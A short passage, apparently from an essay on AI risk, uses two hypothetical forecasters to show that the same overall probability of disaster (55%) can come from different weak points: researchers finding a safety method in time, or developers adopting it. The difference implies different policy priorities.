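A single probability of disaster doesn't show which of these problems is responsible. Suppose one forecaster sees a 90% chance that researchers will find a good enough method in time, but only a 50% chance that developers will then use it. Another sees a 50% chance that researchers will find one and a 90% chance that developers will then use it. If success requires both, each forecaster puts the probability of disaster at 55%. But the first should mainly want stronger rules and less competition, while the second should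 mainly want more research or more time for it.
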